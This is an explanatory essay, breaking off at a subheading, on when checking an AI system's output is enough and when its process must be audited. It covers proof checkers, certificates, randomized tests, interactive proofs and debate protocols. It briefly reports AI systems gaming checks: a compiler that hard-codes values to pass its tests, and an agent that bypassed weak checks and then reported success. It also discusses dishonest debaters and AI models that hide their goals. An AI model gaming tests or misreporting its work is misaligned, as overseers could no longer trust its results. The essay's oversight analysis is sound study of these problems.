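# When checking the output suffices and when the process must be audited

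## Two ways to oversee work: checking the result and auditing how it was made

Overseeing AI work means deciding whether to accept what an AI system has produced. People can do this by testing the finished result or by examining how the system arrived at it. Testing is enough for some work, but for other work nobody can tell a good result from a bad one without knowing something about how it was made. Distinguishing the two kinds of work has become a practical problem because AI systems now produce text, code and mathematical arguments faster than people can read them.

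### Two cases and some terms

Checking the result is enough when the task is to factor a large number. Factoring means finding the primes that multiply to give the number. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge, each the product of two secret primes. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with the help of the company's AI model Claude. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the number and its two 135-digit factors but doesn't describe the method. Readers can still check the answer by multiplying the factors and comparing the product with RSA-896. They can check the last three digits by hand: the factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. Finding the factors was far harder. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, meaning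 30 years of work for a single graphics chip, with Claude adapting existing factoring software to run on such chips.

A slightly smaller number, RSA-260, had been factored two weeks earlier. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted 130 digits on X with the words "divides RSA-260". *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) explained the next day that anyone could confirm this with one division. Lu mentioned only paper and pencil, perhaps as a joke, and Hall supposed that he had tried primes at random and had apparently used no AI. Both suppositions were wrong, but that had no bearing on whether the factor was correct. The computation used a well-known algorithm, the general number field sieve, and took about 4,900 GPU-days. Cognition's coding agent Devin helped develop and operate it.

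Suppose someone asks an AI system whether iron supplements would help them, and it returns a two-page report that answers yes and cites four supporting trials. Even if every citation is accurate, the reader cannot tell whether the system found other trials and left them out (medical researchers call this selective reporting). The iron question comes from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. Ought sketched a procedure for answering it: decide which kind of iron and which benefit to consider, search for papers, keep only the relevant randomised trials with a low risk of bias, and summarise them. If no trials remain, relax the question and repeat. A report from the first pass could be identical to one from the fifth, when the question had been relaxed several times, so a sensible reader would want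 to know which pass produced it.

An *output check* tests a finished result without using any information about how it was made. A *process audit* examines how the result was made, including the steps, the records, the attempts left out, and the actions along the way. An output check needs a *specification*, which states exactly what a result must satisfy to count as correct, and a *checker*, the person or program that accepts or rejects the result. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong result. For RSA-896, the specification is "two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-896". Without the condition "both greater than 1", even a sound checker could accept 1 and RSA-896 itself.

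The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the check to show what people think it shows. In the factoring case, it includes only a program that multiplies, a computer to run it, and a correct copy of RSA-896. Claims about real software need a larger one. For a formal proof about a program, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a correspondence between all of these and the system people actually run.

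For the same piece of work, checking the result may be enough to answer one question but not another. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. Mathematicians can check the ten proofs, but estimating what $2,000 is likely to achieve on an eleventh problem also requires the list of failures.

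A third option, *statistical validation*, tests the system that produces the results instead of checking every result. A reviewer measures how often the system is right on a sample of cases, then relies on that rate for the cases nobody checks. Suppose the reviewer picks 300 of the system's answers at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* passes about 1%. So the reviewer can be fairly confident that the rate is under 1%. But they have no evidence specific to answer 301, and the estimate carries over only if later cases resemble the sample and the system behaves the same when nobody is checking.

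Ordinary software testing works this way, since testers try a program on some inputs and trust it on the rest. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. Tests are even less reliable when a system optimises for passing them. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) that Anthropic built with a team of AI agents in two weeks. It works well enough to boot Linux, but according to de Moura it also hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite, so its test score is a poor guide to how it will perform on other programs.

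### Proofs and the programs that check them

Proofs make output checks useful beyond arithmetic. A proof is a chain of steps from agreed assumptions to a conclusion, where each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Proofs in journals leave many steps for the reader to fill in. A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs in a language strict enough for a computer to check every step. Rewriting an ordinary statement or proof in that language is called *formalisation*.

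Lean, which de Moura began in 2013, is the proof assistant behind most of the AI work on formal mathematics. It is also a programming language, so one can write a program and prove things about it in the same place. A small component called the *kernel*, which de Moura puts at a few thousand lines of code, ultimately accepts or rejects each proof. Users don't have to trust the rest of the system, or the human or AI that wrote the proof. Outsiders have written their own kernels, which can check the same proofs. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, points out that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

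A recent example gives the flavour. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison of Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a compression library found in countless systems, into Lean. Claude then proved a theorem about the result. Written loosely, it is

for all data *d* smaller than 2³⁰ bytes and every compression level *k*: decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

Readers can benefit from the proof without following it, but it helps to read the theorem. In *Lean*, a talk given the following month, de Moura (2026) described the result as a proof "for every possible input", but the theorem only covers inputs up to one gibibyte. That gap is harmless, since the limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof. The equation does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so two programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The evidence that the Lean version does zlib's job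 therefore comes partly from the library's existing tests, which it passed.

### Two reasons to audit a process

People ask for process audits for two different reasons. The first is to find out whether the result is right, which is why the iron report needs an audit. This reason no longer applies when checking the output is conclusive.

The other way is to govern how the work is done, because a correct result does not show that the process was acceptable. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis ran the factorisation on idle GPUs. If an AI agent had instead broken into strangers' machines to get the computing power, it would have returned the same two factors. The break-in would be a *side effect*, a change in the world beyond the result delivered, and multiplying the factors would not reveal it. The process also matters when a person is owed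 reasons. A bank may be right that an applicant would default, but the applicant may still be entitled to know the basis for the refusal.

Adding rules about conduct to the specification does not remove the need for a process audit. If a specification asks for two factors of RSA-896, found without using anyone else's computers, a checker could test the second requirement only by examining a record of the run, which is a process audit. People also can't list every kind of harm in advance. Ought gives "don't cause side-effects we wouldn't like if we understood them" as an example of an objective that nobody knows how to specify.

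### Supervising process, or supervising the question

Ought's essay gave this debate much of its present vocabulary in AI. *Thoughts on process based supervision* attributes it to Stuhlmüller and Byun, who gave most of the credit to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Their essay covers how to build and train AI systems, which is a broader subject than auditing a finished piece of work. They defined process-based systems as those that rest on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps", and outcome-based systems as those that rest on "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final results". They expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between.

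Process audits rest on the idea that people often trust things they have never seen work. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold properly because they understood the plan and the modules, even though they had no track record of similar telescopes to go on. Ought wanted AI to earn trust in the same way, for two reasons. First, many of the most important tasks, such as forecasting over decades, policy and institutional planning, yield outcome data slowly or never, leaving only the quality of the reasoning to train on. Second, any outcome data that do exist usually measure only whether things seem good. It will eventually be easier for a capable enough system trained on that proxy to corrupt the measurement than to do the job.

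However, Ought concedes in the essay that on any single metric "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training". Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems built from separate parts, then moved to end-to-end systems that did much better on the standard benchmarks. A developer who starts with a process-based design will therefore feel constant pressure to tune the whole system for results, after which its parts no longer have separate meanings. One reader who replied to the essay doubted that process was easier to supervise, arguing that thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a network trained for a known outcome. The reader suggested that limited human attention should perhaps go into specifying the outcome better.

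Four years later that suggestion has become a programme within *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills (Bowman et al., 2022, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages that few people could audit, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Given a Lean proof, a human only has to confirm that the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem. After an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026, Miranda added a note saying that the case for this approach had become more urgent, while admitting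 to not understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics.

This answers part of Ought's worry about gaming. A kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how good it seems, and Donaldson observes that an AI system's hallucinations can then at worst waste time and resources. But this protection depends on the quality of the check. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI agent writing verified security software that responded to weak checks by trying to bypass them and then reporting success.

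The standard objection to formal verification used to be the amount of human work it required. The verified operating-system core seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and, by Donaldson's account, around 165,000 lines of proof, all of which people had to work out. In February 2026, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* still listed the need for extensive human guidance among the limits of formal verification. That limit has largely gone. Donaldson, who had never used Lean, completed a sizeable proof in it with AI help, and he dates the change to the models of late 2025.

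The other two limits on that list have held up better. One is that the specification may be wrong, which no proof checker can catch. Miranda agrees, and calls a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof at all. Checking the statement can also take more work than the Fermat example suggests. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, comes with about 32,000 lines of correctness proof, which a reader can skip. It also has about 4,000 lines that define what programs in the various languages mean, and a reader has to check many of these. That is much less than reading the whole proof, but much more than reading one line.

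The last limit is coverage, since many important tasks resist formalisation, and Miranda and Ought differ here. Miranda suspects that most of what people care about, including love, could be expressed mathematically, but calls this a hot take. Ought lists long-range forecasts and policy decisions, which nobody knows how to express that way. The iron report falls between the two. Its statistics could be formalised, and a kernel could confirm that the average benefit across the four trials follows from their published data. But the theorem would still hold if the system had found nine other trials and left them out.

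## Theory: which results can be checked cheaply and conclusively

Factoring is one of many tasks in which checking an answer takes far less computation than finding it. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and even a network of a million people contains more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such groups. But given a list of 300 names, a short program can check that all 44,850 pairs are friends.

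The list is a *certificate*, which is extra information that comes with an answer ("yes, such a group exists") and lets a simple procedure confirm it. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Likewise, if the question is whether a theorem has a formal proof of under a million lines, the proof is the certificate and the kernel of a proof assistant is the procedure that checks it.

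*P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve, not just check, in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the two differ, but experts disagree about how near a proof is. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, while Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), felt "in my bones" that one was not far off. In November 2026, a Lean-verified proof from Anthropic, explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), settled an algebraic version of the question, which concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication.

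Whether P equals NP matters little for oversight. Looking up all 44,850 friendships would confirm that the 300 people are all friends in either case. If P turned out to equal NP, and the algorithm were fast enough to use, people could find the 300 friends themselves. They could also find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). They would then have less need for an AI system to find these answers, but could still check them in the same way.

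A "no" is harder to check than a "yes". An AI system that reports that no group of 300 mutual friends exists has no comparable evidence to hand over. A system that gave up after a minute would return the same "no" as one that had ruled out every group, and no known kind of certificate for this "no" is always short. Many of the answers people want from AI systems have this form, such as that a program has no security hole, that a review has missed no trial, or that no cheaper plan exists.

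### Certificates for both answers

Some problems do have short certificates for both answers. One example is splitting a group of people into two teams so that no two rivals are on the same team. If a split exists, a list of who is on each team certifies it. If none exists, there is always a ring of an odd number of people in which neighbors are rivals. Suppose Ana and Ben are rivals, as are Ben and Cal, Cal and Dee, Dee and Eve, and Eve and Ana. If Ana is on the red team, Ben must be green, Cal red, Dee green and Eve red, but Eve and Ana are rivals. These five rivalries prove that no split exists, even if the group has a million people.

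*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this problem, stated in terms of graphs, as its introductory example. A *certifying algorithm* takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* and a certificate *w*, and a separate checker confirms that *w* proves *y* correct for *x*. Here the algorithm puts one person on the red team, that person's rivals on the green team, their rivals on the red team, and so on, recording who determined each person's team. If two rivals end up on the same team, the algorithm traces both back to the starting person, and the two paths together with the rivalry form the odd ring.

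The user only needs to see why an odd ring rules out a split, not how the algorithm works or even that an odd ring exists whenever a split is impossible. Mehlhorn, in a slide deck also called *Certifying Algorithms*, adds that one could keep the program secret and publish only the checker. That would suit a company that wants people to rely on an AI system's answers without releasing the system.

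More than a hundred certifying algorithms exist, covering most of the problems in an introductory algorithms course. Mehlhorn and Näher built many of them into LEDA, a software library, after a bug in one of its modules convinced them that programs should justify their answers. The checker raises some false alarms because it also rejects correct answers that come with faulty certificates. McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program has a version that is about as fast and is certifying in a weak sense. But the construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which users usually lack.

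### The Pythagorean triples proof

A "no" in the team problem is easy to check because rivalries come in pairs. With triples, an odd ring can no longer serve as the certificate for "no", and the certificate can be enormous. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

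The positive half needs only the colouring, which a computer can check in a second. For the negative half, they wrote the problem as a logical formula with one true-or-false variable per number. The formula requires each triple to contain at least one red number and at least one blue. They then used *SAT solvers*, programs that look for values satisfying such a formula. One solver split the problem into a million cases, and a second found a contradiction in each. The computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 cores.

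As it ran, the solver wrote out a proof in a format called DRAT. Each line adds or deletes a constraint in a way that cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable, so if the lines end in a contradiction, the original formula had no solution. A checker tests each addition by a mechanical rule, and a further proof shows that the million cases cover every possibility. The full proof took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file recording how they had split the cases. With it, anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. The check is conclusive, but it takes not much less computing time than the original search.

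Checking a DRAT proof is an output check, not a process audit, although the proof looks like a log of the solver's work. The checker uses each line only as a step in an argument about the formula, so the proof would be just as good if someone had edited it afterwards or found it by luck.

The checker was an ordinary program and could have had a bug. In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp removed most of this doubt. They converted the proof into a format that lists the earlier constraints used in each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. They then confirmed the whole proof with a checker generated from a development in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) that includes a proof of the checker's soundness. The translation of the original problem about numbers into a formula was still unverified. Heule and colleagues had done it with 19 lines of C,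 short enough to check by eye, and Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp later proved in Coq that if the formula is contradictory, no such colouring exists.

There is also a short explanation of why 7,825 fails. Every valid colouring up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour, and 625 and 7,800 the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, because 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825². So whichever colour 7,825 gets, it completes a triple of that colour. This explanation is much easier to read than the 200-terabyte proof but doesn't replace it, because the statement about every valid colouring is itself a claim that no exception exists. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

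### Random tests

A checker that accepts a tiny chance of error can sometimes work without a certificate. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test for matrix multiplication. Suppose a system claims that *C* is the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices (square tables of numbers), *A* and *B*. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion for *n* = 1,000. Freivalds' test picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. Each of these three products takes *n*² multiplications, so one round takes 3 million for *n* = 1,000.

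If *C* is right, the two columns always agree. If *C* is wrong, they disagree at least half the time. Take a small case:

*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8), *AB* = (19 22; 43 50),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Say the system returns 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 0) the test looks only at the first column, which is correct, and the error gets through. With *r* = (0, 1) it compares (22, 50) with (22, 51) and catches the error. Of the four possible choices of *r*, the two that end in 1 catch it. In general, if column *j* of *C* contains a wrong entry, switching the *j*th entry of *r* between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two sides, so at most one of the two settings can hide the mistake. Twenty independent rounds cost 60 million multiplications and let a wrong answer through with a chance of at most 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.

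This one-in-a-million chance of error applies to every wrong matrix, including one designed to deceive the test, whereas error rates in statistical validation come from a sample of past answers. It holds only if nobody can predict *r* before handing over *C*. A system that knew *r* would be (1, 0) could get the first column right, fill the second with anything, and still pass.

Aaronson describes OpenAI's proof, also from November 2026, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying very large matrices therefore takes about *n*²·²⁵ operations even with the best possible method, while checking the product with Freivalds' test takes about *n*². Proofs that no faster method exists are rare, and Aaronson had not expected a lower bound above *n*² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

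### Questioning a stronger party

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this kind of testing. Their *program checkers* need no certificate, but they may run the program again on other inputs they choose. Suppose a program reports that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A relabelling would certify that the networks are the same, but there is no obvious certificate that they differ. So the checker picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to compare the shuffled network with the first one. If the two original networks differ, a correct program will report a match exactly when the checker picked the first. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one was picked, so the program's answer will be inconsistent with the checker's choice half the time, exposing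 the error. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of missing the error down to about one in a million.

The coin-toss test also works as an *interactive proof*, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A *verifier* with limited computing power questions a *prover* with unlimited power, which may adapt its lies to the questions. The verifier must reject a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does.

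Interactive proofs also work for claims that no solution exists, which were so hard to check for the triples. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how a verifier can check a sum with far too many terms to add up. One can turn a logical formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for each solution and 0 otherwise. The sum of its values is the number of solutions, so to check that there are none, the verifier checks that the sum is 0.

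As a toy example of the method, let *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*. Its values at the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 11, but the prover claims 12.

- The verifier asks for the sum over *y* only, as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 5*x* + 3, which gives 3 and 8 at *x* = 0 and 1, a total of 11. To defend 12, the prover has to send a different line, such as 6*x* + 3.
- The verifier picks a random value, say *x* = 10. The prover's line gives 63, though the truth is 53, so the prover must now defend a false claim about a smaller sum, *f*(10, 0) + *f*(10, 1) = 63.
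- The prover sends 23*y* + 20, which adds up to 63 as required. The verifier picks *y* = 7, where this line gives 181. It then computes *f*(10, 7) itself, gets 111, and rejects.

Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a lie survives a round only if the verifier happens to pick that point. In practice, the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. With 100 variables, none of them squared, and a prime near 2⁶¹, the verifier needs 100 rounds instead of having to compute a sum with 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and the chance that a lie survives is below one in 10¹⁶.

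Interaction makes the verifier's job easy, but the prover still has to work out the true sums, which may be impossible. Nobody could have used this method to avoid the 200 terabytes, because the formula for 7,825 has 3,745 variables after simplification, and the standard prover would have to add up 2³⁷⁴⁵ terms.

Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this in 2008 with a protocol for delegated computation, where someone with a weak computer has a stronger one run a program. They called it interactive proofs "for muggles" because the prover needs no magical powers and does only somewhat more work than running the program takes. The protocol treats the computation as layers of additions and multiplications. It starts with a claim about the output and uses the summing method to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer beneath, until it reaches a claim about the input,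 which the verifier can check directly. The verifier's work grows with the size of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the total number of operations. The verifier therefore saves the most work on wide, shallow computations, in which many steps can run at the same time.

### Debate before a human judge

These protocols need a question with an exact mathematical form, which most questions people ask of AI systems lack. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, also uses a weak verifier, but here it is a human judge who watches two AI systems argue. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One system writes the code and the other, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces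 through the function, and the critic disputes one call to a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

In the original theory, such a debate lets a judge with limited time settle questions far harder than any they could answer alone. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so that an honest one can always find the fault in a false argument. Real systems can't always do this. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent knows one must be false but can't tell which. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments emerged naturally in debate experiments.

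A 2024 version avoided the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form the judge could follow. In the software example, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up much of the saving. *Prover-estimator debate* keeps the short exchanges but changes who has to find the fault. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has buried an error where neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and Alice can't show that any particular one is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against false arguments, with computing effort comparable to Alice's.

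Bob's strategy also defeats some true arguments. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose an argument has a thousand steps, all of them necessary, and Bob lowers the probability of each from 100% to 99.9%. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all the steps hold drops to about 37%. Alice does better with overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the same code, where no single item matters much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust delicate arguments built from imprecise human judgments. That seems reasonable for a policy recommendation, but many long arguments in mathematics need every step, and a proof checker is the better tool for those. Stability is also tricky to define. An earlier version of the work defined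 it with the wrong kind of probability, which made the main theorem incorrect, and three of the researchers found and repaired the error.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for Freivalds' test because it covers the average result over a range of questions, and only once training has brought both systems close to their best strategies. It therefore supports trust in a trained system more than in any one of its answers, and someone would still have to show that training had brought the systems to that point.

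### Guarantees and specifications

Theorems about checking can give very strong guarantees, but only relative to an existing specification. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose constraints each involve three variables. The hypothesis holds that the time any method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables *n*, like 2*ᶜⁿ* for some fixed *c* > 0. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than every such rate. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the bound and reports that a Lean proof accompanied it.

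Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the Lean statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. He also found that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. This does not weaken the refutation, since the hypothesis was about how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large. But someone who wanted a faster SAT solver, and specified it as "an algorithm that beats every exponential rate", would have received a correct, machine-checked answer of no practical use.

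They could at least try again with a better specification, such as a time limit on formulas of a given size. It's much less clear how to write a specification for whether someone should take iron supplements. In the theory of debate, the specification is a set of instructions plus a source of human judgments, which are assumed to be correct. So no theorem about debate can settle whether people's answers to many small questions about iron would add up to good advice.

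## Theory: what a result cannot show about itself

### Results picked from many attempts

Suppose an AI system reports that iron supplements improved reaction times in a trial, with a difference significant at the 5% level. This means that if iron had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large in at most 5% of trials. A reader can confirm the calculation from the trial data. But the system may have tested only reaction time, or it may have tested twenty outcomes, including sleep, memory and mood, and reported only the one that was significant.

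If iron affects none of the 20 outcomes, each test has a 95% chance of showing no effect. If the tests are also independent, the chance that all 20 show no effect is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%.

How strongly a significant result should influence a reader depends heavily on how many tests the system ran. Suppose a trial detects a real effect 80% of the time. If the system ran a single test, a significant result is 16 times as likely when iron works as when it doesn't (80% against 5%). If it ran 20, it would find at least one significant result 64% of the time when iron affects no outcome, and 92% of the time when iron affects exactly one. Finding a significant result is then only 1.4 times as likely when iron has that one effect as when it has none.

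A reader who knows the number of tests can correct for it. The simplest correction divides the threshold by that number, so each of the 20 tests has to pass at the 0.25% level. This brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. But the number of tests is a fact about the process, and the reader can't work it out from the result. The number matters less when the evidence is very strong, since a finding that chance would produce once in a billion trials is still convincing as the best of a thousand. A valid proof needs no correction, however many attempts came before it.

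Medical researchers and psychologists deal with this problem through *preregistration*. Before collecting data, they file a dated plan with a public registry, stating which outcome they will test, on how many people, and with what analysis. Readers can then compare the report with the plan. This commitment stops researchers from fitting their question to the data. Freivalds' test for matrix products relied on a similar commitment, because the system had to hand over its answer before anyone drew the random column and so could not fit the answer to the test.

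Preregistration can also reveal that an analyst chose a test after seeing the data, which a list of the tests run would not show. Suppose an analyst looks through the data, notices that reaction times seem to have improved, and tests only that. They have run one test, but they would have tested sleep if sleep had looked better, so the chance of a false positive is well above 5%.

Researchers can get around preregistration by registering 20 plans and publishing one result, though readers who search the registry will find the other 19 plans. Someone who looks at the data first and registers afterwards is harder to catch. With existing data, an AI system that writes research papers could run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon and then register the one that worked. Only a complete record of what the system ran, stored where the system can't edit it, would expose this. A process audit with such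 a record removes the problem of selection, while an audit with a partial record only reduces it.

### Failures too rare for testing to reveal

Selection is not an issue if a reviewer tests a system on a random sample and reports every result. But the size of the sample then limits what the reviewer can learn. In the earlier example, 300 correct answers out of 300 showed with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1%. The general rule is that after *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To derive it, find the failure rate *p* at which a run of *n* successes would have only a 5% chance:

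(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would therefore have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. That limit is the one people quote most often for catastrophic failures in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

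In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. The expected wait for its first failure is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but they thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

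AI models are much cheaper to copy than flight computers, and testers can often run them faster than they would run in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives only one input a day in normal use, the expected wait drops from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. But they note that someone also has to decide whether each output is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking a two-page medical report, for example, would take long enough to lose most of the gain.

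Fixing faults during testing tends to improve reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that was repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

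They also argue that someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a million hours after the same test, that person would need to have believed something close to that before the test began.

Such a belief is hard to justify. Engineers can load a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will and infer that it will hold under lighter loads. But software usually fails because of an unlucky combination of events, not too much of any one thing, so passing a hard test is little evidence that it will handle easier cases. A delivered model or program can also behave differently on inputs nobody tested.

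A process audit could show that the developers used a method that has worked before. But if we start with no opinion about a method and it then succeeds *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. This also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

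Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and choose the output by majority vote. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that inputs that are hard for one team are often hard for the others. The same worry applies when AI models check one another, especially if they were trained on the same data.

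Process audits therefore reduce the problem of rare failures only a little. A proof does much more, because it covers every input its theorem mentions without sampling. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that the set of such problems was "now empty". Programs such as seL4 and CompCert have since been verified, so the set is no longer empty. Their other reservation, that the formal description may not match the real system, still applies.

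### Work with no agreed standard

Testers can count failures only if they agree on what a failure is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. It calls a task *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few could define exactly what makes it one. The difficult tasks are the fuzzy ones where human judgement is also systematically wrong.

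Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium once thought to carry light. Physicists widely accepted the idea in the nineteenth century despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Physics recovered because people could keep running experiments, and believing in the aether did little harm in the meantime.

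Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, write about *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers want to use AI for more of this research, including judging whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can safely give that system the chance to do serious damage and see what happens, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much it shows.

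Correct pieces of evidence can add up to a badly wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each clear a new AI system, and each had a 10% chance of clearing a dangerous one. If the studies are independent, a dangerous system would pass all ten only one time in ten billion. But if they all rest on one theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, a dangerous system could pass all ten about 10% of the time. Reviewers could check every study without noticing the shared assumption.

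#### Is judging research easier than doing it?

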